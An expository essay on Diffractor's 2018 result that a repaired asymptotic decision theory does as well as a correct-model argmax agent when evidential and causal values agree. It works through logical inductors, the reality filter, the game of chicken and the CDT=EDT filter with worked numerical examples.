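# When evidential and causal decision theory agree: Diffractor's theorem on asymptotic decision theory

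## How asymptotic decision theory chooses an action

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) is a procedure for an agent that faces a decision repeatedly without knowing which of several models correctly describes how its action affects its payoff. In *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018), Diffractor proved that a repaired version of ADT does at least as well, on average and in the long run, as an agent that has the correct model from the start. The result holds if evidential and causal decision theory agree on the value of actions under that model and some technical conditions are met.

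The two ways of valuing an action come from a long dispute in philosophy. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the action whose effects are best. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells it to choose the action on which, once it learns that it takes that action, it expects the most utility. In most everyday choices the two give the same advice. They come apart when an action is evidence of something that it does not cause. Suppose that the people who visit a certain clinic every week are mostly very ill, and that you know nothing else about your own health. Learning that you will visit every week is then bad news, even though the visits do you good. CDT recommends the visits and EDT, on those beliefs, recommends staying at home. (A defender of EDT can reply that you would normally know your own symptoms already, so that the decision to go carries no further news.)

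CDT compares actions by $\mathbb{E}[U(a)]$, the expected payoff when we plug action $a$ into a model of the situation. EDT compares them by $\mathbb{E}[U \mid A=a]$, the expected payoff given that the agent's action $A$ is $a$.

The second expression raises a difficulty when the agent is a computer program, because "This program outputs *a*" is then a mathematical statement about the program's own source code and is already either true or false. Most theories of rational choice assume that the agent has worked out every such statement before it chooses. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) calls this assumption logical omniscience. A program that tried to meet this standard by first running itself to see what it will do would never finish. It therefore needs reasonable probabilities for statements that are mathematically settled but that it has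 not yet worked out, and ordinary probability theory does not provide them.

### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) showed how to compute such probabilities. A logical inductor is a simulated market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and the share's price on day $t$ serves as the sentence's probability on that day. Each day a theorem prover, called the "deductive process", publishes more theorems, which settle old bets. The traders are programs that must compute their orders from the current prices in time polynomial in $t$.

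A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. For example, about one in ten digits of pi is a 7. If the market kept pricing claims that particular far-off digits are 7s at 0.2, a trader could keep selling them in small amounts forever and gain about 0.1 per share on average. The prices must therefore move towards 0.1. The paper's algorithm prevents exploitation by simulating a growing list of traders, each with a limited budget. It sets each day's prices so that their combined orders can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. A trader can still make a finite profit before the prices adjust.

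Prices also yield expected values. Let $X$ be any quantity between 0 and 1 that a program defines, such as a payoff. On day $n$ the inductor's expectation of $X$ is the average price of $n$ claims, each to the effect that $X$ exceeds a certain level:

$$\mathbb{E}_n(X)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\mathbb{P}_n\!\left(X>\tfrac{i}{n}\right)$$

For example, if on day 4 the claims that $X$ exceeds 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 have prices of 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, the expectation is their average, 0.575. For an expectation conditional on some event, traders use contracts that are cancelled and refunded if the event does not happen.

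The guarantee applies only in the limit. It gives no time by which the price of any particular claim must be sensible. The same is true of the decision theories that rest on it, which is why ADT is called "asymptotic".

### Why do without exploration?

The most direct way to turn a logical inductor into an agent is logical inductor decision theory (LIDT), a form of EDT. In each round the agent takes the action with the highest conditional expected utility. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how this can fail when the agent chooses between 5 dollars and 10 dollars and its payoff is the sum it takes. Suppose one trader starts with most of the wealth in the market. It bets on contracts conditional on the agent taking the 10, and drives the expected payoff of that action below 5. The agent therefore takes the 5. The contracts on the 10 lapse, and the trader gets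 its stake back and does the same in the next round. Its bets about the 10 are badly wrong, but it never loses money on them because the agent never takes the 10.

LIDT fixes this by forcing the agent to explore. The agent takes each action with a small probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of its price, using a pseudorandom rule that traders cannot predict. Some contracts on the 10 are now settled, so the rich trader loses money, and the agent learns to take the 10 in all but a fraction of about $\varepsilon$ of the rounds.

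An agent that explores by acting at random will, over many decisions, sooner or later make a disastrous one. The essay treats another drawback as more serious. A random action may differ from the same action taken on purpose, for example in how well others can predict it, so the agent's random trials may be a poor guide to what the deliberate choice would bring.

ADT needs no exploration steps, which Diffractor counted among its attractions in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, posted in September 2018. In the comments under that post, one of ADT's inventors dates it to late 2016 and LIDT to early 2016, very shortly after logical inductors. These dates fit the annual report of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where several of the inventors of logical induction worked. According to the report, *2016 in review* (2017), MIRI researchers began applying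 logical inductors to decision problems during 2016.

*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* describes the original ADT, which had two parts. SADT took a model of the decision problem and imitated whichever strategy did best in it. DDT learned which model to give SADT, choosing optimistically among those that might be equivalent to the real problem. The design handled Agent Simulates Predictor, a hard variant of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. But its guarantees required, among other things, that models respond continuously to small changes in the agent's behavior and that every available strategy converge to a single distribution over actions. They didn't cover even the task of predicting a given sequence of bits. Researchers also set ADT aside for a time because they thought that two ADT agents would crash into each other in the game of chicken. Diffractor's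 September version has looser requirements, and the later theorem builds on it.

### Embedders and the agents that use them

In ADT, an embedder is a model of the decision problem. It is a randomized function that takes an action, or the agent itself, and returns a payoff between 0 and 1. For a choice between two buttons, an embedder might return 0.8 for the left button and either 0 or 1, decided by a coin toss, for the right. The embedder may change from round to round, so we write $E_t$ for the function in round $t$. The only technical requirement is that a computer can approximate the embedder's output probabilities to any desired precision.

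This requirement serves the same purpose as exploration in LIDT. Because an embedder is a function, a computer can work out what it returns for an action the agent never took. A bet on what the embedder returns for "take the 10" is therefore settled even if the agent always takes the 5, and a trader who repeatedly misprices it loses money. The inductor can thus learn the value of every action *within a given model* without the agent trying any of them. Most of ADT's machinery deals with the separate question of whether the model is true of the world.

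An argmax agent has a single embedder $E$ and a finite list $\mathcal{A}$ of available strategies. Each strategy is itself a program, such as "always press left" or "consult a random-number generator in the environment". In round $t$ the argmax agent copies whichever strategy the inductor expects to score highest when plugged into $E$:

$$\mathrm{am}^{E}_t=\underset{a\in\mathcal{A}}{\arg\max}\;\mathbb{E}_t\big(E_t(a_t)\big)$$

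This is CDT in the sense above, because the agent plugs actions into a model and compares their values. Diffractor compares ADT, which has to learn which embedder is right, with an argmax agent that already has the right one.

Let $U_t$ be the payoff that the agent receives in round $t$. ADT requires fast feedback so that the agent can learn how well it has done. After each round, the theorems that the deductive process publishes for the next round include one that gives an interval containing $U_t$. An interval is used because bets are awkward to settle on a payoff with infinitely many digits.

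Suppose the embedder $E_t$ really does generate the payoffs, so that $U_t$ comes from running $E_t$ on the ADT agent with fresh random bits. Diffractor shows that, with fast feedback, the inductor's expected values of $E_t(\mathrm{ADT}_t)$ and $U_t$ then converge. If the first exceeded the second by some $\varepsilon$ infinitely often, a trader could sell small fractions of a share in $E_t(\mathrm{ADT}_t)$ and buy equal fractions in $U_t$ until it had traded one whole share of each. Over many small trades, the randomness in individual draws averages out, leaving most of the $\varepsilon$ as profit. The trader could repeat this indefinitely, which is impossible against a logical inductor.

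The standard of success is sublinear regret. An agent $a$ has sublinear regret relative to a rival $b$ on an embedder $E$ if

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\;\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\big(E_i(b)-E_i(a)\big)\le 0$$

The sum is $a$'s total shortfall against $b$ so far, and dividing by $t$ gives the average shortfall per round. This standard is lenient. If $b$ always earns 1, and $a$ earns 1 except in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, where it earns nothing, then $a$ has lost 100 by round 10,000. Its losses keep growing, but the average is only 0.01 and falling toward zero, so $a$ passes. An agent that lost 0.001 every round would fail.

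### The algorithm, and one round of it

ADT takes as input a finite list $\mathcal{L}$ of embedders, a finite list $\mathcal{A}$ of strategies, a logical inductor with fast feedback, and a sequence of thresholds $\delta_1,\delta_2,\dots$ that shrinks towards zero.

$$\mathrm{me}:=\ulcorner\mathrm{ADT}(\bar\delta,\mathcal{L},\mathcal{A},\bar{\mathbb{P}})\urcorner$$

$$R^{E}_t:=\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_t}\Big(\big|\mathbb{E}_t(E_t(\mathrm{me}_t))-\mathbb{E}_t(U_t)\big|<\delta_t\Big)$$

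$$\mathrm{ADT}_t:=\mathrm{am}^{E^*}_t,\qquad E^*=\underset{E\in\mathcal{L}}{\arg\max}\;R^{E}_t\cdot\mathbb{E}_t\big(E_t(\mathrm{am}^{E}_t)\big)$$

The first line defines "me" as the agent's own source code, with the corner marks standing for quotation. A program can contain a description of its own code by a standard trick from computability theory. The agent looks up the inductor's prices for claims about this code and acts on them. It never runs the code to find out what it will do.

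The second line is the reality filter. It takes an embedder, plugs in the agent, and compares the inductor's expected payoff from the embedder with its expected payoff in reality. The function Ind is a graded yes-or-no test. It equals 1 when the two expected payoffs match, falls steadily as the gap between them widens, and reaches 0 when the gap is as large as the threshold.

In the third line, the agent chooses its action. For each embedder, it takes the inductor's expected score for the corresponding argmax agent and multiplies it by the filter's value. It then picks the embedder with the highest result and does what that embedder's argmax agent would do. The choice is optimistic because, among the embedders that fit reality, the agent acts on the one with the highest expected score.

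In an invented example, an agent can press left, for a reward of 0.5, or right, for a reward of 0.6. It has two embedders. The first returns 0.9 for left and 0.3 for right, and the second is accurate. In the early rounds, the inductor has no evidence against the first embedder, so the agent acts on the estimate of 0.9 and presses left. It receives 0.5 each time. In a later round, the threshold is 0.1, and the inductor predicts from the record that the agent will press left again and receive 0.5.

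| | First embedder | Second embedder |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff with the agent plugged in | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Expected real payoff | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gap | 0.4 | 0 |
| Value of the reality filter | 0 | 1 |
| Promise (payoff of its best action) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Promise times filter | 0 | 0.6 |

The agent selects the second embedder and switches to right. From then on it receives 0.6, but the first embedder returns 0.3 for that action, so the first embedder still fails the filter.

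A small change to the example shows why the threshold has to shrink. Suppose the first embedder correctly returns 0.6 for right, so that its only error is about left. Once the agent has settled on right, this embedder matches reality and passes the filter. Its value of 0.9 for left is then the highest, so the agent goes back to left, where the error shows up again. The inductor cannot be certain of either action, because the agent would then take the other one. Let $p$ be its probability that the agent presses left. The gap is then $0.4p$, and the two embedders score equally when $0.9\,(1-0.4p/\delta)=0.6$, which gives $p=\delta/1.2$. At a threshold of 0.12 the agent presses the wrong button in about one round in ten, and at 0.012 in about one in a hundred. The losses would never fade under a fixed threshold, so the threshold has to shrink for the average loss to go to zero, as sublinear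 regret requires.

### Why the list of embedders must be finite

Optimism is safe only if the agent can eventually rule out every embedder that is too optimistic. Diffractor illustrates the danger with a button that always gives an electric shock and an infinite list of embedders for it. In the first embedder, every press yields a payoff of 1. In the second, the first press gives a shock and every later press yields 1. In the third, the shocks stop after two presses, and so on without end. The list also includes the true embedder, in which the shocks never stop. Each shock refutes another embedder, but there is always one left that fits the whole record and in which every press from the next one on yields 1. The agent picks that embedder, presses the button and gets a shock, and this repeats forever. If the list is finite, the agent eventually rules out all the overly optimistic embedders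 and leaves the button alone.

A reader of the September post suggested borrowing from algorithms for slot-machine problems with infinitely many arms, and penalizing embedders for their complexity. Later end dates for the shocks would tend to take longer to specify, so the penalties could eventually outweigh the predicted benefit. The October theorem instead keeps the finite list. ADT also treats each round as a separate choice, so it has no natural way to plan a sequence of actions that accepts an early loss for a larger gain later.

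## Why the first version fails in the game of chicken

A good case for ADT needs two results. First, an argmax agent with the right embedder must do at least as well as every strategy on its list, or else it is a poor standard. Second, ADT must do as well as that argmax agent. The original ADT paper claimed a proof of the first result. In *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, Diffractor showed that the claim is false and could only conjecture the second result. That conjecture fails in the game of chicken.

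### A false theorem and an evil problem

The original ADT used a smoothed version of argmax, which spread its probability over all the strategies that scored close to the best. The proof put strategies in the same class if their expected payoffs become equal in the limit, and correctly showed that the agent ends up choosing only among members of the best class. The error was to conclude from this that the agent's behavior must converge to that of the first strategy in the class. Two strategies can earn the same amount and still be quite different, and a blend of them can earn less than either.

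Diffractor's counterexample is a matching game. You score 1 if you make the same move as your opponent and 0 if you don't, and your opponent chooses moves with the same probabilities as you. If you always play left or always play right, your opponent does the same, and you score 1. The smoothed agent finds these two equally good strategies and plays each half of the time. Its opponent also plays each half of the time, but chooses independently, so the moves match with probability $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$. A commenter who had thought the proof might be valid agreed that this step was an error after Diffractor pointed it out.

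Diffractor's own version of argmax copies one strategy outright, so it scores 1 in the matching game, but it has trouble with a harder kind of problem. The original paper called a problem fair if all agents that take the same action get the same result. This definition was meant to exclude games that simply fine the users of one decision theory, but the pseudonymous writer drnickbone had already found a way around it in *Problematic Problems for TDT*. A predictor simulates an agent that uses a particular theory, works out which of ten boxes that agent is least likely to take, and puts a million dollars there. The agent can do no better than pick at random, which wins one time in ten. Users of other theories can work out where the money is and take it every time. The problem still counts as fair under the definition, because the payoff depends only on which box the agent takes.

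In Diffractor's two-box version of this "evil problem", the predictor works out which box the argmax agent will take and puts 1,000 dollars in the other. One of the boxes is also shiny, and the agent values it at 10 dollars for its looks. Let $q$ be the inductor's probability that the agent takes the shiny box. The blank box is then worth $1000q$ dollars and the shiny one $10+1000(1-q)$. Whenever $q$ rises above 0.505 the agent prefers the blank box, and whenever it falls below 0.505 the agent prefers the shiny one, so $q$ settles at 0.505 and each box has an expected value of 505 dollars. But the money is always in the box that the agent leaves behind. It collects only the 10 dollars for the shiny box in about half the rounds, or 5.05 dollars on average, while the strategy "always take the blank box" would earn 505. (Diffractor's figures are 502.50 and 5.025 dollars, which don't quite fit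 the stated prizes, but the argument is unaffected.)

The inductor's prediction is correct. In each round the other box does contain the money, and anyone can check this afterwards by running the embedder on the action the agent didn't take. ADT can do without exploration because it can evaluate untaken actions, but this ability also exposes it to this problem.

### Regret-free embedders and Conjecture 1

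Diffractor responded with a stricter notion of a fair problem. An embedder $E$ is "regret-free" if, for every embedder $F$,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\Big(\mathbb{E}_t\big(E_t(\mathrm{am}^{E}_t)\big)-\mathbb{E}_t\big(E_t(\mathrm{am}^{F}_t)\big)\Big)\ \ge\ 0$$

Both terms measure payoffs in $E$. The first is for an argmax agent with the correct model, and the second is for one deluded into using the model $F$. In a regret-free embedder, the agent with the correct model never expects that a delusion would have earned it more. The evil problem fails this test. If $F$ pays 1 for the blank box and nothing for the shiny one, an agent that optimizes for $F$ always takes the blank box and earns 505 dollars, a hundred times as much as the agent with the correct model.

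The same device works for any strategy on the list, because for each one there is an $F$ that rewards only that strategy. So in a regret-free embedder, the argmax agent expects to do at least as well as every strategy on the list. This is the original paper's false theorem, stated in terms of the inductor's expectations and restricted to the problems where it holds.

A variant of the evil problem, in which the predictor empties the box that *whoever is choosing* will take, does pass the test. No agent can get more than the 10 dollars for the shiny box, so none has cause for regret. Diffractor still thought the definition inadequate for general use, because it is specific to argmax and some environments that satisfy it systematically give less to agents that use another decision theory. One could define regret separately for each kind of agent, but then an ordinary game could count as unfair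 to a simple agent.

Diffractor used this definition to state Conjecture 1. Suppose every embedder on ADT's list is regret-free, and let $E$ be any embedder that keeps passing the reality filter, meaning that $\liminf_{t\to\infty} R^E_t>0$. Then the conjecture is that ADT has sublinear regret on $E$ relative to the argmax agent for $E$.

Diffractor's first attempt at a proof nearly works. Let $E$ be the true environment, and suppose that a false embedder $F$ also passes the reality filter and again and again has the highest promise, at least $\varepsilon$ above all the others. A trader can then make four trades:

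- sell a share in $F_t(\mathrm{am}^F_t)$ and buy one in $E_t(\mathrm{am}^F_t)$;
- buy a share in $F_t(\mathrm{ADT}_t)$ and sell one in $E_t(\mathrm{ADT}_t)$.

The first pair brings in about $\varepsilon$ or more, because $E$ is regret-free and so the share in $E_t(\mathrm{am}^F_t)$ costs no more, in the limit, than the promise of $E$. The second pair costs almost nothing, because both embedders pass the reality filter and so give ADT nearly the same expected payoff. ADT now follows $F$, so it takes the same action as $\mathrm{am}^F$. The two shares in $F$ therefore cancel out, as do the two in $E$, and the trader keeps the $\varepsilon$. No trader can repeat this forever against a logical inductor, so a single false embedder cannot keep returning to a clear lead.

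The argument fails when several embedders are tied for best. The trader can no longer predict which one ADT will follow, so it has to use contracts conditional on ADT following $F$. But the price of $F_t(\mathrm{am}^F_t)$ in such a contract may be lower than its ordinary price, because a plan can be worth less given that the agent is carrying it out. Diffractor tried more elaborate trades, and they all failed at this same step.

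### The dispute over chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other and each must either swerve or go straight. Each driver does best by going straight while the other swerves, and worst in a crash. Abram Demski argued in *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* that two ADT agents would crash. Suppose an agent considers the strategy "always go straight" and models its opponent as knowing this and responding as well as it can. The modelled opponent swerves, so going straight appears to be the best strategy. But the real opponent runs the same program, so both agents reason as if they moved first, and both go straight.

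The problem was that ADT would learn the wrong model. Demski did not blame the comparison of strategies, because that part of ADT only uses the model it receives. Demski compared three embedders, each of which has the first driver use the strategy under consideration.

| Embedder | Second driver |
|---|---|
| Copy | The same strategy again |
| Spoofer | An ADT agent that takes its opponent to be that strategy |
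| Delusion | An ADT agent that takes its opponent to be an ADT agent |

If we plug in the ADT agent itself, all three become the real game, ADT against ADT, so the reality filter accepts them all. The agent then picks the most optimistic one, the spoofer, in which a driver who always goes straight meets one who swerves. Demski attributed the failure to the filter testing the agent rather than the policy the agent finally selects, but suspected that changing this might turn ADT into something like LIDT. A commenter proposed requiring the selected policy's value in the embedder, the agent's value in the embedder and the real payoff to all agree. Diffractor later adopted a similar condition.

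ADT also fails to learn the desired model when it plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, as Demski had observed in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski, writing as abramdemski (2017), recommended a different method partly because it handled Agent Simulates Predictor "without getting game theory horribly wrong".

Diffractor rejected the argument about the spoofer because Demski had used the name ADT for two different programs. The second driver inside the spoofer has only one embedder to optimize for, whereas the real opponent has all three. Suppose that ADT settles on going straight. It then crashes in every round while the spoofer keeps predicting that the other driver will swerve, so the spoofer fails the reality filter. The copy and delusion embedders remain, and by Diffractor's account both recommend swerving,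 which contradicts the assumption that ADT settled on going straight.

A commenter replied that the filter would never detect this gap. The filter plugs in the ADT agent, and with that agent plugged in, the spoofer is provably the same game as the real one, including the crash. The spoofer is wrong only about the strategy "always go straight", which the filter doesn't test. That strategy and an ADT agent that happens always to go straight are different programs, so an opponent who can tell them apart may swerve for one and crash into the other.

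The disagreement depends on what an embedder takes as its input. In Diffractor's formal definition the input is an action, so two agents that take the same action must get the same payoff. The spoofer then cannot treat the two programs differently, and Diffractor's reply works. If the input is the agent's whole program, the commenter is right. Diffractor pointed out that the original paper's continuity condition requires agents' payoffs to converge when their behavior does. The commenter agreed that this excludes the spoofer and that the answer might therefore depend on whether ADT allows discontinuous embedders. The original optimality proof relied on the same condition, so it does not apply to the commenter's version of chicken.

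### Chicken without the spoofer

ADT still fails if we leave out the spoofer. In Diffractor's example, a driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, 0.8 for swerving, and 0 for a crash. The true environment is a game against an identical ADT agent. The list contains the copy embedder and the delusion embedder. The three strategies are to swerve, to go straight, and to use a random-number generator to swerve 90% of the time.

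In the copy embedder both drivers use the same strategy, with separate random draws. If each swerves with probability $s$, the expected payoff is

$$0.8s+(1-s)s=1.8s-s^2$$

This is highest at $s=0.9$, where it equals 0.81, compared with 0.8 for always swerving and 0 for always going straight. The argmax agent for the copy embedder therefore swerves 90% of the time.

In the delusion embedder, the agent's choice has no influence on the other driver. Let $p$ be the probability that the other driver swerves. Going straight is worth $p$, swerving is worth 0.8, and the random strategy is worth $0.72+0.1p$, which always lies between the other two. Adding strategies with other odds would change nothing. No mixture is better than both pure actions in the delusion embedder, and the copy embedder's best mixture is already on the list.

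Both embedders pass the reality filter, since both describe the real game when we plug in ADT. So the agent follows whichever has the higher promise, and it cannot settle on either. If it predictably follows the copy embedder, its twin swerves 90% of the time, and going straight is worth 0.9 in the delusion embedder. This is more than the copy embedder's promise of 0.81, so the agent switches to the delusion embedder.

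Suppose instead that the agent predictably follows the delusion embedder. If the inductor's probability that the twin swerves is above 0.8, the agent and its twin both go straight, which lowers the probability. If the probability is below 0.8, both swerve, which raises it. The probability settles near 0.8, and so does the delusion embedder's promise. The copy embedder's promise is higher, at 0.81, so the agent switches back to the copy embedder.

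The inductor therefore cannot predict which embedder the agent will follow. Any lasting difference between the embedders' promised values would make the choice predictable, so the two values must converge, and they converge to the copy embedder's value of 0.81. Let $c$ be the probability that the agent follows the copy embedder, and assume that it goes straight whenever it follows the delusion embedder. Its twin then swerves with probability $0.9c$, which is also the value of going straight in the delusion embedder. Setting $0.9c=0.81$ gives $c=0.9$. This is consistent with the assumption, because when $c=0.9$, going straight is worth 0.81 in the delusion embedder, while the random strategy is worth 0.801 and swerving is worth 0.8.

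| | Copy embedder | Delusion embedder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds in which the agent follows it | 90% | 10% |
| What the agent then does | Swerves 90% of the time | Goes straight |
| Promise | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Real payoff in those rounds | 0.81 | 0 |

This state is self-correcting, because if the agent follows the delusion embedder in fewer than 10% of rounds, going straight becomes worth more than 0.81 in that embedder, and the agent follows it more often. But the twin has the same code and consults the same prices, so it always follows the same embedder as the agent. In one round out of ten both go straight and crash, so the average payoff is $0.9\times 0.81=0.729$.

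ADT therefore earns 0.081 less per round than both argmax agents, and the gap persists. It even does worse than always swerving, which earns 0.8 whatever the other driver does. Diffractor was "moderately sure" that no other stable state exists but had no proof.

In September Diffractor did not know whether this example refuted Conjecture 1, which applies only if every embedder on the list is regret-free. The copy embedder is clearly regret-free, because no strategy scores above 0.81 in it, but Diffractor could not show that the other embedder is too. A month later, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* called the game a counterexample without returning to that question. The loss is the same either way, and it matters more than whether the conjecture is formally refuted.

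The loss comes from the delusion embedder's figure of 0.81 for going straight. As a statement about that embedder the figure is correct. An outsider who went straight in every round against an ADT agent would find it swerving 81% of the time. The ADT agent, however, goes straight on the delusion embedder's advice only in the rounds when its twin does so too. Given that the agent follows this embedder, its expected payoff is about 0:

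$$\mathbb{E}_t\big(D_t(\mathrm{am}^{D}_t)\big)\approx 0.81\qquad\text{but}\qquad \mathbb{E}_t\big(D_t(\mathrm{ADT}_t)\,\big|\,\mathrm{ADT}_t=\mathrm{am}^{D}_t\big)\approx 0$$

Here $D$ is the delusion embedder, and the condition is that the agent follows it. The first quantity is the choice's value under CDT, and the second is its value under EDT. The reality filter doesn't detect the difference because it compares averages over all rounds, and with ADT plugged in, the delusion embedder's average is 0.729, exactly the real payoff. Diffractor's remedy in October was the CDT=EDT filter, which compares the two quantities directly.

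## The two filters and the proof

The simplest repair, ranking embedders by their conditional values alone, is unsafe in general because conditional expectations are unreliable for choices the agent almost never makes. It would work in chicken, though, where the agent expects a payoff of about 0 given that it follows the delusion embedder, and so would avoid that embedder.

### The futarchy hack

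Let $S^F_t$ be the event that the agent follows embedder $F$ in round $t$. The inductor's expectation of a quantity $X$ given this event is a ratio of two ordinary prices:

$$\mathbb{E}_t(X\mid S^F_t)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_t\big(X\cdot \mathbf{1}[S^F_t]\big)}{\mathbb{P}_t(S^F_t)}$$

The bracket $\mathbf{1}[S]$ equals 1 if $S$ happens and 0 if it doesn't. If $S^F_t$ has a probability of 0.001, an error of 0.0005 in the numerator shifts the ratio by 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a market whose prices don't yet reflect how "and" applies to two particular claims. The claim that both are true is priced at 0.12, while one of the two is priced at 0.01, which gives a conditional probability of 1,200 percent. Their definition caps such ratios at 1.

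A rich trader can also distort these ratios on purpose. Diffractor calls this the "futarchy hack", after futarchy, a proposal to choose government policies by conditional bets on their results. Suppose the agent would get 0.6 by following the true environment but currently gets 0.5 by following a worse embedder. The trader bets heavily that the payoff will be close to 0 if the agent follows the true environment. An agent that ranks embedders by conditional value then stays with the worse one. Since the condition is never met, the bets lapse and the trader loses nothing, as when the LIDT agent never took the 10 dollars.

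This trick doesn't work on plugged-in values, but they can be badly wrong about what happens when the agent follows the embedder, as in the game of chicken.

### Weighting each gap by its probability

*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* keeps the plugged-in values and uses the conditional ones only as a check. It multiplies each gap between two expectations by the probability of the choice concerned. This undoes the division in the formula above, so the error of 0.5 in the example shrinks to 0.0005. An unreliable conditional expectation does little harm when the choice is improbable, and when the choice is probable, there is enough evidence to make the expectation reliable.

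Diffractor had already applied this idea to the reality filter in a comment on the September post. The improved filter requires

$$\sum_{F\in\mathcal{L}}\mathbb{P}_t(S^F_t)\cdot\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_t\big(E_t(\mathrm{ADT}_t)\mid S^F_t\big)-\mathbb{E}_t\big(U_t\mid S^F_t\big)\Big|<\delta_t$$

(The comment writes the event as $\mathrm{ADT}_t=\mathrm{am}^F_t$. Two embedders can recommend the same action, so the proof works only if we read this as "the agent selected $F$".)

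The old filter compared averages over all the agent's choices, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out. Suppose the agent follows $F$ half the time and gets 0.8, and follows $G$ half the time and gets 0.4. An embedder that assigns 0.4 to $F$ and 0.8 to $G$ has the right average, 0.6, and passes the old filter. The new filter averages the sizes of the errors, which gives $0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0.4=0.4$, so the embedder fails. All embedders that pass the new filter must give roughly the same payoff for following any embedder that the agent has a real chance of following.

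This improvement alone does not help in chicken. With ADT plugged in, the copy and delusion embedders are both identical to the real game, whichever of them the agent follows. The second test, the CDT=EDT filter, compares an embedder's promise with what the same embedder returns when the agent follows it. The stored copies of the October post have lost their formulas, so this filter, the theorem and the steps of the proof are reconstructions from the post's prose, with constants chosen to fit. The filter requires

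$$\mathbb{P}_t(S^E_t)\cdot\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_t\big(E_t(\mathrm{am}^E_t)\big)-\mathbb{E}_t\big(E_t(\mathrm{ADT}_t)\mid S^E_t\big)\Big|<\eta_t$$

where the thresholds $\eta_t$ shrink towards zero, as the $\delta_t$ do. Let $R^E_t$ and $C^E_t$ be the values of the two filters, graded from 1 down to 0 as before. The repaired agent follows the embedder with the highest value of

$$R^E_t\cdot C^E_t\cdot\mathbb{E}_t\big(E_t(\mathrm{am}^E_t)\big)$$

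If the agent almost never follows an embedder, the CDT=EDT filter has no effect and the agent relies on the plugged-in value. If it follows the embedder often, the embedder passes the filter only if its plugged-in and conditional values nearly agree.

The futarchy hack now fails. Suppose the trader has pushed the conditional value of the true environment down to 0 and the agent follows that environment with probability 0.001. The weighted gap is $0.001\times0.6=0.0006$. At a threshold of 0.05, this lowers the filter's value only to 0.988, and the true environment scores about 0.59 against 0.5 for its rival. So the agent follows the true environment in some rounds, the conditional bets in those rounds settle, and the trader loses money.

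In the game of chicken, the original ADT settled into following the copy embedder 90% of the time and the delusion embedder 10% of the time. The new filter separates the two:

| | Copy embedder | Delusion embedder |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the agent follows it | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Promise | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Its payoff with ADT plugged in, given that the agent follows it | 0.81 | 0 |
| Weighted gap | 0 | 0.081 |

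Once the threshold falls below 0.081, the delusion embedder fails in this state and the agent has to follow it less often. The agent still follows it occasionally, because the weighted gap shrinks as the agent follows it less. Let $q$ be the small probability that the agent still follows it. The twin then swerves in nearly 90% of rounds, so the delusion embedder predicts a payoff of about 0.9 for going straight, and its weighted gap is about $0.9q$. The two embedders score equally when $0.9\,(1-0.9q/\eta)=0.81$, which gives $q=\eta/9$. At a threshold of $\eta=0.045$, the delusion embedder causes a crash in about one round in 200. As the threshold goes to zero, so does the rate of these crashes, and the average payoff rises from 0.729 to 0.81.

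### The theorem and its conditions

Let $E$ be an embedder on ADT's finite list. The theorem has four conditions:

1. The inductor learns the real payoffs on average: $\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathbb{E}_t(U_t)-U_t\big)\to0$.
2. It learns the argmax agent's payoffs in $E$ on average: $\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathbb{E}_t(E_t(\mathrm{am}^E_t))-E_t(\mathrm{am}^E_t)\big)\to0$.
3. $E$ passes the reality filter: $R^E_t\to1$.
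4. $E$ passes the CDT=EDT filter: $C^E_t\to1$.

An embedder that meets the last two conditions is what Diffractor calls a true environment. The conclusion is that ADT has sublinear regret relative to the argmax agent for $E$:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(E_t(\mathrm{am}^E_t)-U_t\big)\le0$$

We have to assume the learning conditions, even though a logical inductor is supposed to learn, because its prices can be sensible while their average error never converges. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with claims that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The claims in a block are either all true or all false, depending on whether some extremely remote digit of pi is even. A reasoner that can't compute the digit should price each claim at 0.5. But each block is about nine times as long as all the earlier ones together, so by the end of a block, nearly all the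 claims so far have the same truth value as the claims in that block. If the argmax agent's payoffs in $E$ followed this pattern, its actual average payoff could repeatedly rise far above its expected average. The second condition excludes such environments, which Diffractor calls not sufficiently "nice".

The condition on real payoffs is easier to accept, because the deductive process publishes an interval for each payoff soon after the round. Diffractor expected to derive it by Kelly betting, in which a trader stakes a fixed fraction of its wealth each time so that a small, steady advantage compounds. But traders may not have access to the published theorems or to the amount of wealth they would have left in the worst case. Diffractor proposes modifying the inductor to give each trader its worst-case wealth as an extra input, which would make the condition hold automatically.

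A similar betting argument supports the reality-filter condition if the real payoffs come from running $E$ on the ADT agent with fresh random bits. The deductive process must also publish the agent's actual action promptly, so conditional bets can be settled.

Nothing comparable guarantees that $E$ passes the CDT=EDT filter. In chicken, the delusion embedder describes the real game accurately and still fails. The theorem applies only because the list also includes the copy embedder, and it guarantees that ADT does as well as the copy embedder's argmax agent. Diffractor observed that the known toy problems of this kind all seem to have a second, equally accurate description in which the agent's action influences the opponent and the two values agree. This pattern comes from a few examples, and no theorem shows that it holds in general.

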